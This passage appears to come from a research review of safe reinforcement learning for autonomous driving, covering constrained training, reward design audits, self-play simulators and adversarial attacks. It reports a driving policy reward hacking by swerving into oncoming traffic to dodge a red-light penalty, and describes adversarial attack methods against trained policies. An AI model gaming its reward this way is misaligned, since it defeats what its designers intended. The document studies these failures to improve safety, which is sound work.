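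This implies the theorem that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible once the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated". A car locked in a garage for good is incapacitated in this sense.

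### What the theorem does not imply

The theorem describes behaviour as time goes to infinity and gives no rate, so it cannot be used to predict how many times a car will crash in its first year. It also applies only to agents that meet its demanding definition of optimality. If developers freeze a car's weights before deployment, the car will not make the eighth swerve unless its policy already favours swerving. It may still be unsafe for reasons outside the theorem's scope.

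An agent can also keep learning and still decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs up every computable explanation of its experience, may do this. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which one action always gives a reward of ½, and another gives nothing before some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the date ever coming. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. The expected loss from another try is then greater than the expected gain, so the agent gives up on the second action and may miss a large reward.

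The proof fails at a different point if the agent starts with some knowledge of the world. The agent had to consider the second world possible because it could not rule out any computable environment in advance. Engineers can rule out a world in which swerving into a lorry for the eighth time brings lasting high reward. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that draws on such knowledge from a mentor, such as a human pilot. Mentee explores only by handing control to the mentor, so its exploration is only as safe as the mentor. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor while handing over control less and less often.

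Cohen and colleagues argue that safe exploration is a fundamental problem because their result is so general. They contrast it with self-driving car crashes, a difficulty that they say might go away as AI advances. For driving, the theorem is best read as a limit on design goals, since no agent can be guaranteed both to find the best behaviour in every conceivable world and to survive the search. Developers have to give up part of the first guarantee, and practical methods differ in how they do it.

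### Training against a cost limit

The most common approach in practice is to set a limit on expected cost and let training find a policy that meets it. The penalised objective from the previous section, J(π) − λ(K(π) − d), becomes a training method once the algorithm adjusts the price λ as it goes. Each round of this Lagrangian training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of drives and record the rewards and costs.
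2. Average the costs to estimate K(π).
3. Update the price, called the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + α(K(π) − d)), where α sets the step size.
4. Adjust the network's weights to increase J(π) − λK(π), then start again with the new policy.

The Lagrange multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit d and falls while the cost is below it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that λ is therefore essentially a running total of past violations, and it lags behind the policy's current behaviour.

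Suppose the limit is 25, the untrained policy costs 65 per drive, α is 0.01, and the policy will only become safe once λ reaches 2. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 per round, so the policy stays over the limit for at least five rounds. λ then keeps rising until the cost drops below 25, and by then it may be so high that the policy becomes overcautious. λ then falls, and the cost can climb back over the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified these oscillations as a cause of violations during training. Their method adjusts λ according to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, as well as the running total. Zhang and colleagues also estimate the disturbances that affect the cost and tighten the limit gradually, which deliberately allows some excess cost at the start.

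Designers could also start with a high multiplier. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, notes that a low initial value delays the search for safe policies. Even a perfectly chosen multiplier would not prevent the first violations, because it only determines how heavily violations are penalized, and the network still has to learn which actions cause them.

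Failures continue after the multiplier has settled because the limit applies only to an average. With a limit of 0.01 collisions per trip, a training run of a million trips could stay within the limit throughout and still include 10,000 collisions. The average also covers different kinds of trip, so if one trip in a hundred takes place in thick fog, a policy that crashes on every foggy trip and on no others meets the limit. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents that must reach a goal. Its constrained baselines only had to succeed with probability 0.95 averaged over starting states, rather than almost surely from each one.

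### How often agents exceed the limit

Zhang and colleagues measured violations during training on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including one where a simulated car pushes an object and another where a racing car drives to a goal. Costs in such tasks come from events like touching or displacing a hazard (*SB-TRPO*, 2025). The table shows the share of training in which the cost exceeded the limit for two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which both restrict how far the policy can change in one update. It also refers to two remedies, PID, which Stooke and colleagues proposed, and ADRC, which Zhang and colleagues proposed.

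| Multiplier update | PPO, CarPush | PPO, RacecarGoal | TRPO, CarPush | TRPO, RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68% | 81% | 55% | 64% |
| PID | 62% | 72% | 45% | 49% |
| ADRC | 42% | 47% | 29% | 34% |

Better updates help, although some of these figures have a spread of 20 percentage points or more. Even the best combination in the table was over its limit for more than a quarter of training. Policies also had violations after training. On a task with a swimming robot, trained PPO policies had a violation rate of 28% with PID and 14% with ADRC.

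In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested finished policies on a larger scale, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and 500 million training steps per run. They called a policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. Ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, was safe in 12% of cases, and PPO with a fixed penalty for each unit of cost was safe in 50%. PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier was safe in 96%, but it was the best-performing safe method in only two of the 24 cases. The threshold is also lenient. In the tasks with a speed limit, each step above the limit adds 1 to the cost, so a robot that speeds on 24 steps of every episode still counts as safe.

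The pattern is similar in driving simulators. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained cars on 20 random road maps in the MetaDrive simulator, tested them on 20 others, and counted collisions and lane departures. PPO's count stayed above 10 per drive throughout 10 million training steps. On the test roads it averaged 15.25, and the car reached its destination on 71% of drives. Adding a multiplier to PPO cut the count to 2.56 and the success rate to 63%. TRPO with a multiplier averaged 1.57 but completed only 27% of drives. Hu and colleagues' own method, which adds a second multiplier for danger in the next few steps, did best on both measures, at 1.31 and 91%. That is a large improvement on PPO, but a car that averages more than one collision or lane departure per drive is nowhere near fit for a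 public road.

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) trained five constrained methods in the MetaDrive simulator on 5,000 recordings of real traffic from Waymo's public dataset, then tested them on 1,000 more. Other vehicles in the simulation reacted to the car. A crash added 2 to a scenario's cost, as did leaving the road. The learned policies' average costs ranged from 1.15 to 2.61 per scenario, compared with 0.16 for a replay of the recorded human driving. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned policies, since the recorded route had already worked once in that traffic, but the gap is at least sevenfold even after training.

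All these figures count events in a simulator, and many of the events are minor. They are good evidence that training an agent against a limit does not keep it within that limit while it learns, but much weaker evidence of how often a real car would hurt somebody.

### What prior knowledge buys

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that requiring safety during learning is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify any policy as safe without assuming something about how the system behaves. Two recent methods show how much an agent can gain from such assumptions.

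In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, perhaps from a simulator or old data. They also assume that the system changes smoothly, with known bounds on how sharply, and that the agent's learned model is calibrated, meaning the true behaviour lies within the model's error bars. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the drive to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

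Suppose the limit is 5 and the car has incurred a cost of 2. Ignoring discounting, it may take an action with a pessimistic estimate of future cost of 2.5, but not one with an estimate of 3.5. As the model improves, its error bars shrink, so the estimates become less pessimistic and the cautious policy takes over less often. The agent tries riskier actions inside its learned model, where a simulated drive ends when the cautious policy would take over. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning, and that the agent's performance approaches that of the best safe policy.

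Vignola and colleagues' algorithm samples many models of the system that are consistent with what the agent knows, rather than relying on a single pessimistic estimate. It accepts a policy only if the policy meets a slightly tightened cost limit in every model. With enough samples, at least one model is very likely to be close to the truth, so a policy that is safe in all the models is safe in reality. The proof assumes a starting model with a known error bound and at least one policy that is safe under every system within that bound. The proof can require many samples, though Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

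They also prove that learning ends after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach from a safe starting policy through a continuous series of safe changes. If the best policy lies on the far side of an unsafe region, the agent may never find it, a loss we would expect from Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

In simulation, SOOPER stayed within its limit throughout learning on all five tasks where the starting policy had trained under slightly wrong physics. Vignola and colleagues' method did the same on two pendulum swing-up tasks, while a version that checked only the average model violated the limit on both.

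Both groups then had a real remote-controlled race car learn to reach a goal behind tyre obstacles, making 60 decisions a second. SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator. Over five runs, it ended with about twice that policy's reward and met the cost limit throughout. Vignola and colleagues started from recorded drives of the real car, and over three runs their method improved the reward while staying within the limit. Checking only the average estimate led to higher costs during training.

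These results are impressive because the cars learned on a real track without breaking their limits. But eight runs with a model car are only modest statistical evidence. The hardware versions also estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and these estimates may not be calibrated as the proofs require. Both guarantees limit only the expected cost, so they too permit occasional crashes. Vignola and colleagues measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a car that brushed a tyre could still be within its limit. Both groups name stricter limits on individual states as future work, along with learning that does not require someone to reset the car after each episode.

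### Learning in simulation

Training an agent entirely in a simulator is a strong answer to the problem of unsafe states visited during learning, because simulated crashes hurt nobody. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares methods that train entirely inside a learned simulator with an ordinary algorithm that trains in the task itself, which is to drive a car while keeping off the grass. The ordinary algorithm spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before reaching its best performance, while the simulator-trained methods spent none there during training.

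Unsafe exploration can be useful when it is harmless. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) describes a driving model that first trained mainly for progress. Its progress score rose from 81.7 to 88.8, while collisions and other unsafe events became more frequent. A second stage of training then restored safety, and this order gave a better overall result than training for safety first. The same sequence would be too dangerous on a public road. If a car learns only in simulation and then drives with frozen weights, the case for guarantees depends mostly on how the finished policy behaves rather than on harm done during learning.

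Training in simulation is a weaker safeguard when the simulator differs from the road. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained their five methods on nuPlan, another dataset of recorded traffic, and tested them on the Waymo scenarios. All five had higher costs than the same methods trained on Waymo data, from 6% higher to almost three times as high. Results were mixed when the methods were trained on Waymo and tested on nuPlan, and one did better on nuPlan after training on the more varied Waymo scenarios. Slight noise in the simulated distance sensor raised one method's cost from about 2 to more than 10. Both datasets ran in the same simulator, so these tests don't measure errors in the simulator's physics.

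A learned simulator is also limited by its data. It is most reliable in situations already recorded, and records of serious accidents are scarce for the same reason that accidents are hard to learn from.

Simulation also cannot remove the risk if the agent keeps learning after deployment. Developers may want it to keep learning because the policy that works best in a simulator is seldom best for the real machine, as the race car showed. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports bursts of violations when a learning agent meets unfamiliar conditions. A shield can reduce such violations, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate shields greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training. However, a shield too depends on knowing in advance which actions are dangerous.

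## Simulator tests of driving policies trained on reward

Even if a car learns safely in a simulator, its behaviour on the road still depends on the reward it was trained on. Researchers can examine that reward directly or test the trained policy in simulated traffic, and the two methods give very different impressions of how safe the policy is.

### An audit of published reward functions

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. The 19 included every such paper they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues and several from respected autonomous driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten to study more closely, asked the papers' authors for missing details, and then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward is flawed, while failing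 any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving rather than an outcome, with no argument that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly paid for ways of driving |
| Preference order | A worse drive earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards failed |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 failed |
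| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies earn reward through unwanted behaviour | No blatant cases |
| Missing outcomes | The reward omits something important, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the trained car behaves well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as when a drive ends | 9 of 10 papers |

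Reward shaping can speed up learning, but it can also discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, reduces the reward a car gets for moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues checked how the ten reward functions rank a car that stays parked against one that drives well until it crashes halfway. They could make this comparison for nine, and seven of those gave the crashing car the higher return. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where road standards don't apply. In a reward function for driving through a roundabout, the car earned 5 points for every tenth of a second at its best speed and lost 10 for a collision. They estimated that crashing halfway earned about 600 points, while staying parked lost 50.

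The other two rewards scored parking above a certain crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. One of the two, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018, is for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 point for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Suppose a crossing takes 4 seconds, any crash happens halfway, and a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit. The returns are then:

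- Successful crossing: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- Crash: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- Parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If p is the proportion of attempts that succeed, driving and parking have the same expected return when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five successful crossings for every crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one collision every 0.11 km. A car that crashes slightly less often than that scores higher under this reward than a parked one.

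The strictest of the nine rewards had a break-even rate of one collision per 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

These figures depend on assumptions about each task, but changing the assumptions doesn't fix the rewards. If the parked car at the intersection scored 0 instead of −1, the break-even rate would still be one collision every 0.26 km. To lower it to one per million kilometres, the designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 90 million, which would make the return extremely noisy, as the variance lemma showed.

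Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy penalty could teach an inexperienced policy never to move. They suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. They also propose expressing every outcome in money, so that designers no longer have to guess how to weight them. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life.

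The audit is strong evidence that these researchers' rewards did not reflect how safe a car should be, but weaker evidence about how the trained cars drove. The break-even rate is the crash rate at which driving stops being worthwhile, and a policy can crash much less often than that because every crash it avoids still raises its return.

### Gigaflow

The best evidence for training on reward alone comes from self-play, the method AlphaZero used to learn Go. Copies of one policy control all the road users, so the other drivers improve too, and the policy keeps facing new problems without any recordings of human driving.

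In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy through self-play in Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. Gigaflow ran 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

Simulating very long driving distances is a practical way to learn from rare accidents. Even a policy that crashed only once in 3 million km would crash about 500 times over 1.5 billion km. The training algorithm also discarded about 80% of the policy's experience, keeping the moments when an action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected.

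The reward has nine terms. An agent earns points for reaching its goals, moving forward and keeping to its lane. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light. It also loses a tiny amount for each moment it spends moving. Several of these terms encourage a particular way of driving, so the reward would probably fail Knox and colleagues' check for reward shaping.

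Most of the reward weights vary at random from one agent to the next. Some agents lose more than 3 points for a collision and others lose almost none, so the traffic includes reckless drivers. Each agent observes only its own weights and has to learn to drive safely among neighbours it cannot predict. The simulator also causes up to 5% of agents to be occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% to brake sharply for no reason.

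Gigaflow discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so waiting at a red light reduces the value of reaching a goal. A ten-second wait reduces it by about 3%, and a two-minute wait by about a third. If a light stays red for long enough, running it can bring more discounted reward than waiting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training, which left this incentive in place but gave the policy no chance to learn it. They report that the policy also waits at longer red lights in tests.

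Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three public benchmarks without training it on any of the benchmarks' recorded driving, and it beat the best specialised systems on all three. On nuPlan, which scores safety, progress and comfort in scenes based on real traffic, it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the previous best. In Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's recordings, it had a collision in 187 of 44,097 eight-second scenes. The researchers reviewed all 187 and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. They were assessing their own policy, but their judgement is plausible because replaying the recorded human drives in the same simulator produces a higher collision rate (0.61%, against 0.43% for the policy).

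In a separate long test, every world contained 50 vehicles, all driven by the same policy with its weights set for cautious driving. On average, a vehicle covered more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it hit something or left the road.

### Simpler rewards and human conventions

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used a reward with only three terms: 1 point for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. They trained a small network for a day on one graphics processor and tested it on 10,000 unseen scenes from Waymo's dataset. About 99.8% of the cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so a car collided once per 34 minutes of driving. Human drivers collide far less often than that, and the scenes didn't even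 include pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

If every crash keeps the car from reaching its goal, driving earns more on average than standing still, which earns 0, as long as fewer than about 57% of drives end in a crash. The policy nevertheless crashed far less often than that, probably because a car can usually avoid a collision without giving up much progress, so even a small penalty is enough. The size of the penalty matters when safety and progress conflict, as they did in the overtaking example.

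The same policy did much worse in unfamiliar situations. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, so the cars had to turn round or reverse, and the success rate fell from 100% to 54%. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those scenes brought it back to 100%, but developers can only retrain a policy this way for weaknesses they have noticed.

In self-play, a reward for reaching a destination without crashing doesn't specify which side of the road to use or who should go first. Copies of the policy may settle on conventions that work among themselves but not with people, and tests among those copies cannot reveal the problem. *SPACeR* (2025), another paper on self-play driving, also describes this risk.

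In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested a driving policy trained purely by self-play, which earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Its collision rate was 1.0% among copies of itself and 2.7% among replays of recorded human traffic. Recorded drivers cannot react, so the policy could not have avoided every collision, but it was at fault for a collision in 2.1% of scenes, or about once every seven minutes.

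They then trained a second model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the self-play policy for departing from that model. At-fault collisions fell to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for a policy that relied on imitating 52 days of recorded driving. However, the share of drives that left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, so the combined rate of the two failures fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%.

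### The Tartu study

Researchers at the University of Tartu set out to build a system like Gigaflow that could eventually drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes two policies they trained on a detailed map of the city. One uses a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and the other uses a simpler design called Deep Sets.

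Their reward closely follows Gigaflow's. The car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint and small amounts for moving forward and keeping to its lane. It loses points for hitting other vehicles or the road edge, crossing a stop line at a red light and accelerating harshly. The reward does not cover stop signs because the map does not distinguish them from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu, and the researchers did not want their car to stop at every give-way sign.

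As in Gigaflow, the weights vary between agents, so the results show how much the size of a penalty matters. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the road edge hit it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum did not reduce the rate further. Sisask and colleagues suggest that there is little to gain from hitting the edge, which fits the explanation above for why light penalties can work. Collisions between vehicles differed in that a heavy penalty on one driver does not protect it from another driver with a light one. About half of these collisions involved at least one car with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of pairs include such a car.

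The table compares the two Tartu policies with Gigaflow's. The first three rows come from CARLA, a simulator with hand-designed hazards. CARLA's driving score, out of 100, rises with the share of the route the car completes and falls with each infraction.

| Test | Gigaflow | Tartu Transformer | Tartu Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes, score | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| CARLA LAV routes, score | 99 | 17 | 27 |
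| CARLA Longest6 routes, score | 92 | 23 | 18 |
| Waymax, collision rate | 0.43% | 2.20% | 4.32% |

The study does not show that Gigaflow's results were wrong. The Tartu networks are about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, and the Transformer trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow also trained on variants of CARLA's maps, which were new to the Tartu policies. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

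In CARLA, the Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow did, so collisions explain little of the difference in their scores. The Transformer lost most of its points by running red lights, ignoring stop signs and leaving its route. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of these failures and worked out what had caused them, which is the most useful part of the study.

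### Reward hacking, missing incentives and mismatched rules

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by the Transformer and found reward hacking in about 16% of them. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and the car loses points only if it touches the line. The policy had learned to avoid the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane to get around the line, then driving through the intersection.

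The reward weights help explain why. At the settings used for testing, the penalty is 1 point for crossing a red line and about 0.025 points per tenth of a second for driving the wrong way. A one-second detour through oncoming traffic therefore loses about 0.25 points, a quarter of the penalty for crossing the line. The designers wanted the car to wait, but the reward penalized it for running the light only if it touched the line. Sisask and colleagues propose a penalty for being in the intersection on red, which would close this loophole.

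The other 84% of violations came from a mismatch between the two simulators' rules. These cars had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. The training simulator allows this, but CARLA counts a violation if a car has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red. Fixing this mismatch would raise the policy's CARLA score without necessarily making its driving safer.

The reward had no term for stopping at stop signs, so the policy had no incentive to do so and no loophole to exploit. In 62% of the 117 violations that Sisask and colleagues watched, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a danger. Most of the violations were therefore consistent with the designers' aim of a car that stops only when it has to give way.

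The missing incentive had more worrying effects in tests on the Tartu map. In 63 of them, two cars approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other facing a stop line. They never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one case. The cars had learned to negotiate without using the stop lines, which works when both run the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. In another 64 tests, a pedestrian walked across a crosswalk, and in 15% of them the policy drove across in front of the pedestrian.

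Adding a missing incentive can be difficult. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has given way properly, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers instead.

Gigaflow's policy almost never ran a red light in CARLA, even though its developers appear to have modelled lights in nearly the same way. Sisask and colleagues do not know why. This suggests that a reward with a loophole does not always produce a policy that exploits it. A good test result therefore does not show that the reward is free of loopholes, and a policy trained for longer or on another map might exploit one.

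### Kilometres between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare their 3 million km with two figures for human drivers. American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, and one study of San Francisco found a crash every 24,800 km. Taken at face value, the first comparison makes the policy more than three times as safe as the average American driver.

The simulator records every contact and every departure from the road, whereas many minor human crashes go unreported to the police. This difference makes the policy look worse by comparison. The other differences between these figures make the policy look safer than it would be on a road.

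Most important, all the other drivers in the long test were cautious copies of the same policy. Gigaflow's results in Waymax, where a simple driver model controls the other cars, give some idea of how much this matters. The 44,097 scenes add up to about 98 hours of driving. The developers judged five of the collisions avoidable, which is about one every 20 hours, compared with one every 17.5 years in self-play. The comparison is rough because the settings differed and the Waymax scenes begin in the middle of traffic, often at busy moments. But the rates differ by a factor of several thousand, which is far too much for the self-play figure to depend on the policy alone.

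The policy also receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers. A real car must estimate these from imperfect sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that their work largely leaves out perception, and that claims about the physical world require transferring such a policy to a real vehicle. The Tartu policies also assume perfect observation.

Hazards missing from the simulator have a large effect when the measured rate is so low. Suppose that on real roads a kind of debris appears once every 100,000 km and causes a crash one time in ten. This alone adds one crash per million kilometres. A policy with one incident per 3 million km in the simulator would then have four in the same distance on the road. Running the simulator for longer would make the original estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

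As the policy improved, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that rare simulator bugs were causing most of the remaining incidents. The simulator recorded some cars as leaving the road because its map had gaps less than a millimetre wide. The team found such bugs by watching videos of collisions and off-road events, and fixed them. This method is good at finding bugs that create false incidents, but it would miss a bug that hid real ones, because the videos would not include those drives.

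Simulator tests show that reward alone can produce skilled driving, including merges and unprotected turns that nobody programmed, and they allow a fair comparison between policies that face the same scenes. They also let developers find faults cheaply and correct the reward before the car reaches a road. For example, a policy that drives into the oncoming lane to get around a red light is dangerous whatever the simulator's other shortcomings. But 3 million km of simulated driving without an incident shows only that a policy can handle the traffic, sensors and hazards its developers thought to include.

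## Experiments that attack trained policies

Attack experiments go further than ordinary simulator tests because a computer searches for situations in which the policy fails. These searches have found surprising weaknesses in policies that perform very well on average. For example, a Go program far stronger than any human loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

### What an attacker can change

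An attacker can alter what a policy observes, for example by tampering with a camera feed. An attacker can also act in the policy's environment without touching the sensors, for example by swerving towards a self-driving car to see how it reacts. Attackers can also interfere with training, which can leave the finished policy with a weakness.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access can read the network's weights. One with grey-box access can run the network on any input but cannot read the weights, and one with black-box access can only watch what the policy does.

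Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, treat security as a separate problem from safety. They argue that even if an agent has a provably safe policy for avoiding collisions, someone who perturbs its sensor readings can still make it crash. The proof applies only when the agent's observations are accurate, and the same tampering may also give a shield false readings.

### Small changes to what a policy observes

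An observation attack replaces the true state sₜ with a false one, ν(sₜ), before it reaches the policy. No number in the observation may change by more than a small bound ε. In the notation used earlier, the attacker's problem is to

minimise over ν: E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with aₜ drawn from π(· | ν(sₜ))

subject to ‖ν(sₜ) − sₜ‖∞ ≤ ε at every step

Here ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single number. The policy picks its action from the false observation, but the reward and the next state follow from the true one.

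A tiny ε can matter because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a policy scores an action by a weighted sum of 28,224 pixel values, with positive and negative weights of about 0.1 in size. If every pixel changes by 0.001 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 28,224 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about 2.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.017. For small changes, a network often behaves roughly like a weighted sum, so a policy that copes well with camera noise can still fail under a deliberate perturbation no larger than the noise.

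*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested this on policies for four Atari games, trained with three learning algorithms. Each policy received the last four frames of the game as 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. With white-box access and ε = 0.001, the attack cut the score by half or more in many cases. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), an independent study of Pong, also found that very small perturbations easily fool a trained policy.

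The brightness levels of an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so nobody could see a change of 0.001. An 8-bit camera would also round this perturbation away, so an attacker working through one would need larger changes, which Huang and colleagues tested too.

Huang and colleagues then tested an attacker without access to the target. The attacker trained a separate policy for the same game, computed perturbations that fooled it, and used them on the target. This attack was weaker, especially when the attacker did not know which learning algorithm had produced the target, but it still lowered the score significantly in most games. They suggest that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy in a similar way, but every attack in their paper was digital.

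A wrong action can do more harm in a sequence of decisions than a wrong label does in image recognition. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point for every step it completes, and an attack causes a wrong action with probability 0.001 at each step. If a wrong action ends the drive, the car loses about 5 points on average over a 100-step drive and about 368 over a 1,000-step drive. The loss grows about 75-fold when the drive is ten times as long, because a car that makes an early mistake also loses all the points it would have earned later.

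Errors do not always build up. If a perturbation nudges a car slightly to the left, the car can steer back at the next true observation. Lasting harm requires a mistake that leads to a dangerous state or a situation where the policy has little experience. An attacker who plans over the whole drive can wait until a perturbation would cause such a mistake. Huang and colleagues perturbed each frame without planning ahead, so their results may understate what an attacker who plans could do.

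### Opponents that win by falling over

Other road users can change a car's camera images only by moving around in front of the camera, not by editing pixels. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Policies* whether such movement alone can defeat a trained policy.

They used simulated robots that compete in pairs. In one game, a runner has to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers had black-box access and trained a new opponent against a frozen victim for 20 million steps. Freezing the victim makes the attack an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, since the victim's behaviour becomes part of the environment:

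T_attacker(s, a) = T(s, a, a_victim), with a_victim drawn from the victim's fixed policy

Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze a policy after validating it, which gives an attacker a fixed target to train against.

The normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. The adversary collapsed into a contorted heap, and the runner lost control when it saw this. When the runner could not see the blocker's position, it beat the same adversary in 99% of games. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, without physically getting in its way. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough.

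The attack was less reliable in a sumo game, where an adversary that falls over loses at once. There the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two of the three victims. Blindfolding the runner as a defence made it more vulnerable to the normal blocker, whose success rate rose from 47% to 78%.

Gleave and colleagues also retrained the runner against the adversary. This worked against that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that won by physically interfering with the runner.

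These robots were far from expert, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. One way to test this is to attack a policy that is extremely good at its task.

### KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains by self-play much as AlphaZero did. It combines a neural network with a search that examines possible continuations before each move. Its strength depends largely on the number of positions it examines, called visits. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

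In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked the Go program KataGo with grey-box access, which let them query its network but not see its weights. Their adversary trained against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with weak ones, and used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until the result was settled, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker, as the version with it won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it.

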